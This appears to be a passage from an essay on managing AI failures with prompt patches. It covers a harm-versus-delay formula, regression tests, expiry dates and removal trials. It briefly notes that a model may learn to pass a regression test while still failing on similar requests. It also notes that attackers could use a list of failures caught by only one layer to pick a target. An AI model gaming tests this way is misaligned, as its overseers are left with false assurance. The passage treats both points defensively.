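Deferring a failure is often sensible, especially when people are being harmed now, the real fix will take a long time, and the patch is easy to remove. The goblin problem was not urgent, but it met the other two conditions. GPT-5.5 was already in training, and a line in a prompt took almost no effort to add and could be removed at any time.

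The usual objection is that a patch removes the pressure to find the cause. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant approves 20 unsafe doses a week and a corrected model is 12 weeks away. Without a patch, that means 240 unsafe approvals. A prompt rule that stops 75 percent of them would reduce the total to 60, unless it also made the AI company less hurried. If a patch stops a share s of the failures, the real fix needs T weeks, and the patch delays that fix by D weeks, the patch does more harm than good when

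(1 − s)(T + D) > T, or D > sT / (1 − s).

Here D would have to exceed 36 weeks. If the rule stopped only 30 percent of the failures, D would have to exceed just over five weeks. The calculation overstates the patch's benefit because it ignores false refusals and assumes that the rule stays equally effective as customers find new ways to ask. It still suggests that a good patch is usually worth having, but that a weak one needs a deadline.

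Deferral is much harder to defend when a single failure would be catastrophic. If a patch stops 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, the remaining 1 percent may be a reason to withhold the model until there is a better fix. Deferral is also a poor choice for weights that a company is about to publish, because anyone who downloads them can strip the patch or train it away, and the developer can't update those copies later as it could a hosted model.

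### Owners, expiry dates and removal trials

Someone has to come back to a deferred failure, so each patch should have a named owner and a short note of the failure, its suspected cause and what would make the patch unnecessary. Each patch also needs a regression test, a set of requests that engineers run after every change to check that the failure has not returned. The test should include the original request, varied rewordings and harmless questions that resemble them. The owner should keep some of the requests from whoever trains the model and replace them from time to time. Otherwise the model may learn to pass the test but still fail on similar requests.

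An expiry date on a patch forces its owner to decide whether to keep it. A style rule can be deleted by default on that date, but deleting a safety rule automatically would be reckless. A safety rule should stay until its owner has tested the system without it.

A good time to do this is when a new model arrives. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions, instruction files and task prompts to avoid overloading the model with text. Anthropic has removed several hot-fixes from Claude's prompt in this way.

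Removing patches one at a time gives misleading results when two layers catch the same failure. Engineers can get better results by first running all the regression tests with every patch off to list the failures that the stack is deferring. They can then restore the patches and remove them singly and in pairs, which takes 55 runs for ten patches.

Such trials carry their own risks. Running them on real customers would expose those customers to the failures, so a company should use a separate copy, or let the stripped-down version answer in the background without sending its replies to anyone. Someone may also forget to switch a layer back on. A copy that engineers have trained on harmful examples is itself dangerous, and they should guard it closely and delete it afterwards. The results are sensitive too, because an attacker could use a list of failures that only one layer prevents to choose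 which layer to target.

The least visible risk is that a test finds no failures only because it is too small. To be fairly confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 requests, engineers need about 30,000 trials without one. Few teams will run that many for every rule, so they should be slow to drop a short rule that guards against a rare disaster, such as the pharmacy's dosing rule. Even if a new model answers several hundred dosing questions correctly without that rule, it is worth keeping one line in the prompt to guard against a question that nobody thought to test.
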